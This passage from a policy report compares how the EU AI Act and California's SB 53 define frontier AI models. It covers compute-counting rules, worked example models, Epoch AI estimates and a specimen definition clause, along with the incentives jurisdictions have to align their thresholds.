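P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens would also take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Neither formula settles which work to include. The EU's guidelines go into much more detail on this than California's statute.

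| Work | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts unless the data are publicly accessible | No rule |
| Training the parent of a distilled model | Does not count | No rule |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | Does not count | No rule |
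| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or builds on | Counts | Counts for a modified foundation model; no rule on merging |
| Safety evaluations and failed experiments | Does not count | No rule |

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warned in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that "cumulative" compute under the AI Act is hard to measure. They recommended counting by default all computation that directly updates a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The Commission starts from a broader rule, under which providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

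This rule is much broader, as its treatment of synthetic data shows. If a developer has a model write 100 training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. Public synthetic data are exempt because a developer may be unable to tell them from other public data.

California's statute, as reproduced by AGORA, counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Synthetic data is not listed, but the total "shall include" the listed items, so a court could decide that other work also counts. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^25 for private synthetic data would report 1.1 × 10^26 to the Commission, but could argue in California that its model is below the threshold.

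Whether Model C is a frontier model in California could also depend on how its developer counts reinforcement learning compute. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers before each update to its parameters, which can take much of the compute. Both laws appear to include the compute used to generate answers, the EU through its general rule and California by naming reinforcement learning. But if 2 × 10^25 of C's 3 × 10^25 FLOP were used this way and the developer left them out, the total would be 9 × 10^25, below California's threshold.

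Distillation is harder to classify. D's developer can leave out the compute that trained the larger parent model. However, the parent's outputs are synthetic data, so under the guidelines the compute used to generate them appears to count if the outputs are private. Suppose the parent used 6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate D's training text, and D's figure excludes it. Including it would bring D's total to 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, and the scope overlap would be 3/5.

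The result also depends on how the developer made D. If the developer cut down the parent's weights and retrained them, the EU would count the parent's training compute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that distillation and pruning (removing parts of a model) both produce small models that inherit much of a larger model's behaviour. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold.

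It may also matter whether the same company made both models. The European Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one reason models are hard to tell apart. A regulator might therefore treat D as a later version of its parent and give it the parent's classification. That would be hard to reconcile with the rule that leaves out the parent's compute, and the Commission's guidelines do not resolve the conflict.

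Even a developer that knows what to count may not have an exact total. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. For B, reported at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, that margin gives a range of 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26. The whole range is far above the EU's threshold, but California's threshold falls inside it, and SB 53 provides no margin of error. B's developer might therefore have an estimate accurate enough for the EU and still not know whether it has duties in California.

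### Who is responsible for model E

Model E has two developers. The first used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the second independently modified the result using another 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change. Its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. For E, a third of the original training compute is 10^26 FLOP, and the second company used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original had systemic risk, the EU presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, and the second company must notify the Commission.

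The first company remains responsible for the original model. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, confirms that both companies may have to comply. The second company needs to cover only its changes in its technical documentation, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

A company that knows less about the original model can end up with more duties. If the second company had used only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 27% of the original model's compute, it would normally not have become a provider. But if it did not know the original model's compute and could not estimate it, the European Commission would apply a fallback threshold of one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company would be far above that threshold and would become a provider.

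California has no one-third rule, so its ordinary test for a frontier developer applies. E's two developers each used more than 10^26 FLOP, so both probably qualify if modification counts as training. The second company would then have to publish a transparency report when it releases E. A frontier developer must also report incidents involving "its frontier models", but it is unclear under the act whether E still counts as the first company's model for this purpose.

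The uncertainty is greater if the second company used only 8 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 can be read as counting only a company's own compute, in which case the second company is not a frontier developer, or as also counting the original run, which would put it far above the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the test for a frontier model as cumulative across initial training and later changes, but this does not settle whether another company's compute counts when deciding who is a frontier developer. The privacy lawyer Haley Fine, in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, considers it unrealistic that fine-tuning would bring a company to 10^26 FLOP. Her argument assumes that only the company's own compute counts, since the original run would otherwise already put it above the threshold.

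Fine's assumption seems the better reading. If the original run counted, a small firm that made a material change to a freely available frontier model would become a frontier developer, however little compute the firm itself used. In SB 53's findings, the legislature states an aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

That reading leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another modifies it with 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, so the result is arguably a frontier model in California, but neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so neither has any duties. In the EU, both companies would have duties, because the original exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the modification used 44% of the original's compute. An analyst should record which company each law holds responsible, as well as which models it covers.

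California's vetoed SB 1047 had a clearer rule for fine-tuned models than SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while SB 53 has no such threshold.

### Epoch AI's counts of real models

Few developers publish their training compute, so anyone applying the test to real models has to rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It also names 22 that it believes used less, though it cannot rule out that they reached that level. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the list misses more than a year of releases.

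Only two of the 33 have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which spans California's threshold. Eight other models, including OpenAI's o3, have no numerical estimate. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is on the list at 6.4 × 10^25, although CSIS, also using Epoch's data, placed it above 10^26.

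At face value, the list gives a scope overlap of 2/33, or about 0.06, far below the 3/4 for the invented models, most of which are close to or above California's threshold. The current figure is probably higher, because the missing models are newer and developers have tended to use more compute over time. The list also doesn't establish which models the laws cover, because it includes models worldwide, some of which may not be on the EU market, and one that was still in training.

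Epoch AI searched recent releases from the leading laboratories, benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models on the repository Hugging Face. When developers disclose enough, it calculates training compute from a model's size and training data, or from the hardware and training time. Otherwise it often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known training compute. Epoch rates nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It does not count fine-tuned variants separately.

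Errors of that size would change the result for the five invented models. If each figure could be 2.2 times too high or too low, B and C might be below California's threshold and D might be above the EU's. In the worst case, the EU would cover all five models and California only E, for an overlap of 1/5. An analyst working from outside estimates should therefore give a range for scope overlap and name the models that could fall on either side of a threshold.

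The number of models above each threshold is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030 the median projection is 235, and the scenarios range from 61 to 528. These projections count a model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek's R1 is counted together with V3, the model it came from. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but Epoch's list is already longer than that.

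The scope overlap should rise as more models pass both thresholds. The 2030 projection Sexton cites implies an overlap of 239/357, or about 0.67.

### How long a tenfold gap lasts

Growth in training compute also determines how soon the largest models pass from the EU's threshold to California's. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If it grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is g^t times as large. It has grown tenfold when g^t = 10, so:

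t = ln 10 / ln g

A developer whose largest model has just reached 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 about 17 months later if its compute grew fivefold a year (2.303 / 1.609 ≈ 1.4 years). The delay would be 20 months at fourfold growth and 15 months at sixfold growth.

The first models to cross the two thresholds were released further apart. OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. Grok 3, the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26 FLOP, followed 23 months later. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten, but Grok 3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, which works out at almost exactly fivefold growth a year. These two models are not independent evidence for Epoch's estimate, because its trend covers the same period.

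The calculation's weakness is that it assumes steady growth. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, citing Epoch AI, that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than Grok 3 used in early 2025. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a run more than ten times the size of Grok 3's by then. Developers may have trained such models without disclosing the compute, or growth may have slowed. If it slowed to twofold a year, the gap would last 3.3 years.

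The 1.4-year figure also applies only to developers that keep pace with the largest training runs. Others will continue to train models between the two thresholds long after the leaders have passed both.

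## Drafting a definition that several legal systems can adopt

Drafters who want one definition to work in several legal systems must first decide which part of it has to be the same everywhere. They could align the concept (the description in words of the models that a law targets), the method of counting training compute, the numerical threshold, or the resulting set of models.

### Choosing what to align

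The concept is the easiest part of a definition to agree on. The Seoul commitments and the EU's AI Act already describe almost the same thing, general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A shared concept helps a court understand what a law is for, but developers can't use it to tell whether the law covers their models. If California copied the EU's concept and kept its own threshold, the two thresholds would still differ.

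A common method for counting training compute would give a developer one figure to report everywhere, but each jurisdiction would still have its own threshold. The method would also need rules for difficult cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether to count the repeated work when a training run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release.

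Aligning the compute threshold is the most visible step, but it achieves less if jurisdictions count training compute differently. Take the five invented models, and suppose a Californian regulator counted only pre-training, while the EU counts all training. With today's thresholds, the scope overlap would be 2/4. Aligning only the counting would raise it to 3/4, aligning only the threshold at 10^26 would raise it to 2/3, and aligning both would raise it to 1. The threshold matters more for the real models on Epoch AI's list, because most of them fall between the two current thresholds.

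Two jurisdictions could also keep their own wording and agree to use one list of models. That guarantees the same coverage, but whoever maintains the list decides which companies have duties, and many legislatures would refuse to give up that decision.

A drafting group with limited political support should probably start with the counting method, where local values matter least. It can add a concept and leave the number in brackets for each legislature to fill in.

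### Grounds for putting a model in the category

Drafters can define a frontier model by its training compute, its tested capability, its position relative to the best models, its developer's size or its inclusion on an official list. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging any threshold by how early a developer knows whether a model meets it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The five options differ most in how early the developer knows the result and whether outsiders can verify it.

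| Ground | When a developer knows | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Operators of the computing facilities |
| Tested capability | After training | Testers with access to the model |
| Position relative to the best models | After training, and again when rivals release models | Anyone with comparable test results |
| Developer's size | From budgets, or when annual accounts close | Auditors and tax authorities |
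| Official list | When the authority publishes its decision | Anyone |

**Training compute** does well on all three tests, and fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it. But it can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that SB 1047, the California bill vetoed that month, would almost certainly not have covered it. Models of this type also give better answers when they compute for longer before responding, and a training threshold excludes that computation. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend compute only as a first filter, to identify developers for closer scrutiny. The Commission's power to add or remove models gives the EU a second stage of this kind, which the American states lack.

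A drafter who adds a second criterion must decide whether a model has to meet both criteria or only one. *Legal Considerations* compares two versions of SB 1047 that differed on this. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many, so its scope would have widened as algorithms improved. The final version required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, so its scope would have narrowed as computing became cheaper. Two jurisdictions that shared a threshold but made these different additions would cover increasingly different sets of models.

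**Tested capability** is closer to what legislators care about, and better algorithms don't make it obsolete. Executive Order 14110 used a compute test in the interim, but its main definition covered models that could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make weapons or evading human control. Nobody can test a model before it exists, however, so tested capability is a poor basis for duties that apply during training. The result also depends on the test and on how long the model is allowed to reason, so two regulators could classify the same model differently unless they standardize both. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous finding triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. Bommasani and colleagues still consider risk evaluations promising, because they match the purpose of safety policy, and suggest that testing by the British and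 American government institutes may show which evaluations to trust.

**A relative test** compares a model with its contemporaries, so legislators don't have to raise a number as the technology improves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Its authors consider the two definitions similar, except that theirs also covers systems.

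The definitions could give different results if progress stalled. Suppose the best benchmark score has not moved for 14 months and a company releases a model that equals it. The Forum's definition excludes the new model because it doesn't outperform one that has been in wide use for over a year, while the definition from Brundage and colleagues includes it because it is level with the best. Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope, but this follows more clearly from the Forum's wording than from their own.

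The greater difficulty with using a relative test in a statute is that a developer's status depends on what its competitors do. Brundage and colleagues accept that tests based on compute, revenue or spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also point out that a test of general capability misses models that are dangerous in one field and mediocre in others.

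**An official list** makes clear which models are covered without relying on companies to classify themselves. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York to show that leaving this decision to companies can lead to "widespread null compliance". However, the developer of a new model has to wait for a decision. A law can also cover whatever is not on a list. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, any chemical missing from an official inventory counts as new, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. *Legal Considerations* suggests that a frontier law could similarly cover models with unfamiliar risks until regulators understood them.

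### Regulating large developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on a company's characteristics. The sample wording in their proposal, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in July 2025, covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

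They argue first that individual models have become a poor guide to risk. A company can combine several models with other software, or run hundreds of small ones in parallel, so the training compute of any one model is weak evidence of what they can do together. Companies change more slowly than their products, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

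Some dangers also have little to do with a model's properties. A developer may fail to protect an important algorithm from a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in a firm's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. By contrast, a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later.

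Their third argument is that an entity-based law would not need to define when a changed model counts as new. A law that requires disclosures for each new model does need that definition. Under an entity-based law, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys.

The authors consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. They concede that their approach would then be inadequate on its own, but argue that the leading developers would still need separate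 rules.

Bommasani and colleagues raised the problem of small developers three weeks before the Carnegie paper appeared. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can develop influential and potentially risky models. They also warn that general measures of company size cover large firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. A threshold based on AI spending excludes those firms but still misses small developers.

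An entity-based law would still need some definition of a model, because the sample wording covers only spending on "advanced artificial intelligence models" intended for a wide range of intellectual tasks. Jurisdictions would also have to agree on which costs to include, when to count the cost of chips that last several years, and which exchange rate to use. Accountants have more experience with these questions than with counting FLOP, but national accounting rules already differ on some of them.

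Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss mixed tests, such as a law that applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and spend a certain amount each year. Two months later, California enacted a similar law that uses revenue instead of spending. A shared text can define a frontier model in one provision and set the company-size test in another, so that a jurisdiction can adopt the definition alone.

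### Where a model ends and a system begins

Anyone who counts a model's training compute has to know which parts of an AI system belong to the model. Yuanyuan Sun and colleagues examined the boundary between the two in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They screened 896 academic papers and included 37, and they reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models.

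Definitions of "model" also use the word in two senses. In the older sense, a model represents something else, such as a robot's environment or the patterns in a body of text. In the newer sense, it is the component of a system that does the reasoning. Many official definitions derive from OECD texts that mix the two.

The boundary between model and system can determine who is responsible for harm. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model's because components of the system had elicited the behaviour.

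For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues define an AI model as "trained parameters and their architecture", where the architecture is the exact specification needed to run the parameters. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. They decide whether something belongs to the model by asking whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters.

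| Item | Part of the model? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| Adapter (a small set of trained parameters attached to a model in fine-tuning) | Yes |
| Mixture of experts (sub-networks that work together on each answer) | Yes, as a single model |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | No |
| Database that the system searches while answering | No |
| Temperature (a setting that affects how the system selects its output) | No |
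| Filter on inputs or outputs | In some cases, if it has trained parameters |

Filters are a weak point in this scheme. A filter that uses machine learning passes both tests, yet the paper elsewhere classes filters as parts of the system. Another rule in the paper suggests an answer, because it treats several trained parts as one model only when they produce a result together and cannot produce it alone. A language model can usually answer without its filter, so under this rule the filter is separate from the model.

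They acknowledge that their definition does not settle how much someone must change a model to create a new one. They advise legislators to follow technical usage. If a term is too narrow for a law's purpose, they recommend adding explicit provisions rather than stretching its meaning, and if no technical term fits, they recommend creating a new one.

### The Seoul definition and a model bill

The companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition is short and contains no number that could go out of date. It suited voluntary commitments, which each company applied to its own products.

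A regulator would find it hard to enforce a definition that covers "models or systems" that "match or exceed" the capabilities of "the most advanced models". The phrase "models or systems" leaves unclear what is covered. Read literally, "match or exceed" might cover only the top model and any that equal it. If "the most advanced models" means a larger group, the definition doesn't specify how large it is or which tests determine membership. The wording is more useful as a statement of purpose alongside a measurable test.

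The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states. It would treat frontier models as products, so that injured people could sue the models' developers under product liability law. The bill puts the number 10^26 in brackets, which drafters commonly use to mark a value that each legislature may change.

However, the number appears in the bill's definition of a developer, and its definition of a frontier model has no compute threshold. A legislature that changed the bracketed number to 10^25 would therefore add developers but no frontier models. A model qualifies as a frontier model if it can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and reasoning, and could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of critical infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control.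 A small companion chatbot might qualify, because it uses language and reasoning and could cause severe psychological harm. The category could therefore be much wider than California's.

Such a broad test is easier to justify in a liability law, because a court applies it after an injury, with evidence of what the model did. A developer deciding in advance whether it must publish a safety framework has no such evidence.

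The bill's treatment of generality is worth borrowing. The Future of Life Institute judges a model by what it can do, whether the ability comes from original design or later fine-tuning, and excludes models designed and deployed exclusively for a single well-defined task. This avoids having to decide, as the American statutes require, whether the developer designed the model for general use.

### An illustrative specimen clause

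The following clause is an illustration. No legislature or organisation has adopted it.

> **1. Core (adopted unchanged)**
>
> (a) An AI model is a set of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. Trained parts that can produce a result only together are one model.
>
> (b) A general-purpose AI model is an AI model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever its developer designed it to do.
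>
> (c) A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training compute exceeds the threshold in part 2.
>
> (d) Training compute is the total number of integer and floating-point operations used to train a model, counted under part 3.
>
> (e) The person who trains a frontier model is its developer. A person who trains someone else's model further is the developer of the result only if the result is a frontier model and the further training took more than a set fraction (see part 2) of the original model's training compute.
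>
> **2. Numbers (each jurisdiction decides)**
>
> The threshold is [10^26] operations. The fraction is [one third].
>
> **3. Counting annex**
>
> (a) Training compute covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning.
>
> (b) It covers the generation of synthetic training data, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible.
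>
> (c) It covers another model's training compute if the new model starts from that model's weights, but not if the new model learns only from that model's outputs.
>
> (d) It does not cover safety tests, failed experiments or customers' use of the finished model.
>
> (e) A developer may rely on a documented estimate made in good faith until it has better evidence.
>
> **4. Exemptions (each jurisdiction chooses)**
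>
> A jurisdiction may lift duties for [academic research], [models not yet released] or [national defence]. An exempt model is still a frontier model.
>
> **5. Commentary (not binding)**
>
> The category is for models that are among the most capable of their day. The threshold is a practical proxy for that capability. A system prompt, a search database or a filter that the model can run without is not part of the model.

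The core supplies its own definitions of "AI model" and "general-purpose AI model" because many adopting jurisdictions will have none. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They found that three-quarters of the binding instruments relevant to general-purpose AI did not define it. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategy documents, which have less legal force.

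The brackets show that the threshold is the main political choice. Jurisdictions may prefer different thresholds depending on which developers they host. According to Schwab and colleagues, outside estimates put the models of Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below California's threshold of 10^26. A Canadian law with the same threshold would currently cover foreign developers but not Cohere.

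The counting annex mostly follows the European Commission's guidelines, which settle questions that the American statutes leave open. A legislature could enact the core and let an agency issue the annex as a regulation. *Legal Considerations* explains that agencies can write more detailed rules than legislatures and change them more easily, but that statutes are harder to challenge in court.

A US federal statute that uses this arrangement should expressly authorise the agency to define the term. In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted "small electric motor" in an energy statute to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The agency won in 2011 because courts then deferred to reasonable agency readings of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), and *Legal Considerations*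 suggests the agency would probably have a weaker case today. An agency that redefined training compute without clear authority could face a similar lawsuit.

The exemptions remove duties but keep the model in the category. Two jurisdictions with different exemptions can therefore keep the same list of frontier models, and the scope overlap does not shrink when one of them exempts its universities. The EU would have to restructure its law to adopt this part, because its definition excludes models in research and development before release.

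The commentary records the purpose of the clause and gives examples, which helps courts interpret it in similar ways. It should not contain conditions that developers must meet to avoid a penalty, because a non-binding text is a poor basis for punishment.

### Testing the clause on distilled and modified models

The distilled Model D is a useful first test. Under the annex, every jurisdiction would include the compute used to generate D's private training text and arrive at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. D would be a frontier model where the bracketed threshold is 10^25 but not where it is 10^26, so regulators could classify it differently while agreeing on its training compute.

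The annex also keeps the EU's rule for models that start from a parent's weights. If D's developer had made it by cutting down and retraining a parent model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, D would be a frontier model at either threshold, even if it were no more capable than it is now.

Drafters could remove this difference by counting the parent model's compute for every distilled model. But a university student who trained a tiny general-purpose model on a few thousand answers from a large chatbot would then count as a frontier developer. A jurisdiction that wants to cover powerful distilled models would do better to add a designation power like the EU's, though its list of frontier models would differ from those of jurisdictions that did not add one.

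Model E tests the rule on modification. The second company's modification used 40% as much compute as the original model, so that company becomes the developer of the modified version, and the first company remains responsible for the original. The result is the same under the EU's guidelines.

The clause also covers a case that California's law may not, in which one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 4 × 10^25. Under the clause, the second company is the developer of a frontier model.

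The clause fails if the second company adds only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model, but the addition is 22% of the original. Neither company has duties, because the first company's model was below the threshold and the second company's change was too small. Reducing the fraction to one fifth would solve this case but cover more companies that make modest changes. Any fraction above zero leaves a similar gap, and a fraction of zero would make a company responsible for a trivial adjustment that took a model over the threshold.

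A fraction of compute also doesn't measure the effect of a change. A company might remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute instead uses a test of whether someone changed a model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way that its developer could not reasonably have foreseen. This could catch a dangerous change that uses little compute. But the bill also requires the change to be the proximate cause of the harm, so a regulator could not use the same test to assign duties before harm occurs.

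### Legal certainty where penalties attach

A company should be able to tell in advance whether a law exposes it to penalties. Sun and colleagues recommend legal definitions that a non-specialist can apply from the text alone, using features that someone can observe or document. The compute threshold in the specimen meets this standard better than the words "competently" and "wide range", which require judgement. That judgement will rarely matter for language models at 10^26 FLOP, but it could matter for image or video models, or if a jurisdiction chose a much lower threshold.

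The rule on estimates deals with uncertainty about the count. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but a later calculation produces 1.02 × 10^26. Under the specimen, the developer would have to comply once it had the better figure, but would not face penalties for the period before that. Because the rule gives developers a reason to choose low estimates, it requires documentation that a regulator can inspect.

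### Translation and terms with a local meaning

The number itself can be mistranslated. In English, 10^26 is one hundred septillion, but in French and German a "septillion" is 10^42, so a literal translation would set a threshold that no developer could reach. A shared text should print the number both as a power of ten and as a 1 followed by 26 zeros, in case the superscript is lost. It should also state that FLOP means a total number of operations. Even in English, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047's threshold as operations "per second", and CSIS made the same mistake. Translators also need to preserve the difference between exceeding a threshold and reaching it.

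Words with an established legal meaning cause a different problem, because a court may apply the meaning it already knows. "Provider" looks like the European equivalent of "developer", but a company becomes a provider under the AI Act by placing a model on the market or putting it into service, and a developer under the specimen by training one. If a translator used "provider" and a court applied the AI Act's meaning, a company that trained a model only for internal use might fall outside the law.

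"Control" has several meanings even within one country. American labour, banking and corporate law use different tests to decide when related companies count as one. The Future of Life Institute includes a parent company only if it has day-to-day managerial authority over AI development, whereas California's test for affiliates has no such condition. A shared text that measured a developer's size would need its own definition of control.

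The model bill deliberately relies on local law to define "manufacturer", using the meaning in the enacting state's product liability law and adding to it. This lets the bill fit into fifty existing bodies of law, but identical wording could produce different results in different states. That may be acceptable for liability, where the states already differ. For a shared category of frontier models, drafters should avoid terms borrowed from local law in the core definition and put a table of the nearest local equivalents in the commentary, noting where each differs.

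## Choosing a non-binding instrument

A shared definition like the specimen clause has no legal effect until a legislature enacts it or a regulator applies it. Its drafters could publish it as a model law, a uniform act, a set of principles or a technical standard. None of these obliges a jurisdiction to keep the definition, so before choosing one, drafters should ask whether jurisdictions would want to keep it.

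### Two jurisdictions and one threshold

Suppose the EU prefers a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California prefers 10^26, but both benefit from using the same one. In each pair of invented payoffs below, the EU's comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | If differing is costly | If differing is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Both use 10^25 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Both use 10^26 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
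| Each keeps its own number | (1, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |

The table leaves out the outcome in which each adopts the other's preferred number, since neither would choose it.

If the EU and California would each do worse with different thresholds than with either shared one, neither has a reason to abandon a shared threshold once they have chosen it. Suppose both use 10^25. California would prefer that both used 10^26, but if it changes its threshold alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 1. The EU has the same reason not to switch alone if both use 10^26. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, although the two may argue for years about which number to choose.

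If using different thresholds does little harm to California and the EU, a shared threshold won't last. California can raise its payoff from 2 to 2.5 by leaving a shared threshold of 10^25 for its own 10^26, and the EU can do the same by leaving a shared threshold of 10^26 for its own 10^25. Once each uses its own threshold, neither gains by changing alone.

In *The Economic Implications of Uniformity in Law*, Kozuka (2007) separates the benefit of removing a difference between laws from the benefit of adopting a better rule. In this game, each jurisdiction gains 1 from using its preferred number (3 instead of 2). Matching the other jurisdiction adds 2 when a mismatch is a serious burden (3 instead of 1) and 0.5 when it is a minor one (3 instead of 2.5). A match lasts if the jurisdiction that gave way gains more from matching than from using its preferred number.

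For some payoffs, a match would benefit the two jurisdictions together but would not last. Suppose each gets 2.2 from keeping its own number, for a combined payoff of 4.4, compared with 5 if they match. A match at 10^25 would give the EU 0.8 more and California 0.2 less, so the EU could offer California a concession worth between 0.2 and 0.8, perhaps on how to count training compute. But California could accept the concession and later return to 10^26. A binding agreement would be most useful in this situation. If each instead got 2.5 from keeping its own number, the combined payoff would be 5 with or without a match, so even a treaty would create no gain to share.

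### What would change the payoffs

Matching definitions are more stable when differences would cause more problems, such as separate audits or incompatible counting rules. American states have another reason to match, because conflicting state laws strengthen the case for Congress to preempt them all. Similar worries have encouraged states to cooperate before. Kobayashi's *The non-uniformity of uniform laws* traces the founding of the Uniform Law Commission in 1892 partly to fears that federal courts were displacing state law.

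How strongly a jurisdiction prefers its own compute threshold depends partly on the developers it hosts. A country whose largest developer trains models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP may prefer a threshold of 10^26 to exempt that developer. This preference would weaken if the developer's next model exceeded 10^26. A government that wanted to supervise its own developer closely would prefer the lower threshold.

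Growth in training compute can both help and hinder voluntary alignment. As more models pass both thresholds, the two laws cover more of the same models, so the difference between the thresholds matters less and there is less to gain from aligning them. Each jurisdiction also has less reason to insist on its own threshold, which makes alignment easier. Growth helps overall only if jurisdictions' reasons for keeping their own thresholds weaken faster than their reasons for aligning them.

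Competition for developers would change these incentives. Suppose a jurisdiction that stopped using the shared number could attract enough investment to raise its own payoff to 4, while the other's fell to 0. Even a jurisdiction that already had its preferred number, with a payoff of 3, would then want to leave, and a voluntary agreement would fail however useful a shared number was. So far this is only a possibility to watch for.

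California chose a threshold of 10^26 in 2025, a year after the EU had enacted 10^25, and neither has changed its threshold since. This is consistent with the difference being a small burden, but it could also happen if the burden were large and each side were waiting for the other to give way. Asking developers how much the difference burdens them would be a better test than looking at the thresholds.

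### Why governments choose soft law

International rules vary in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give a third party, such as a court, to interpret them. The hardest law ranks high on all three, but a rule can rank high on one and low on another. For example, the specimen's counting annex is very precise but would not be binding.

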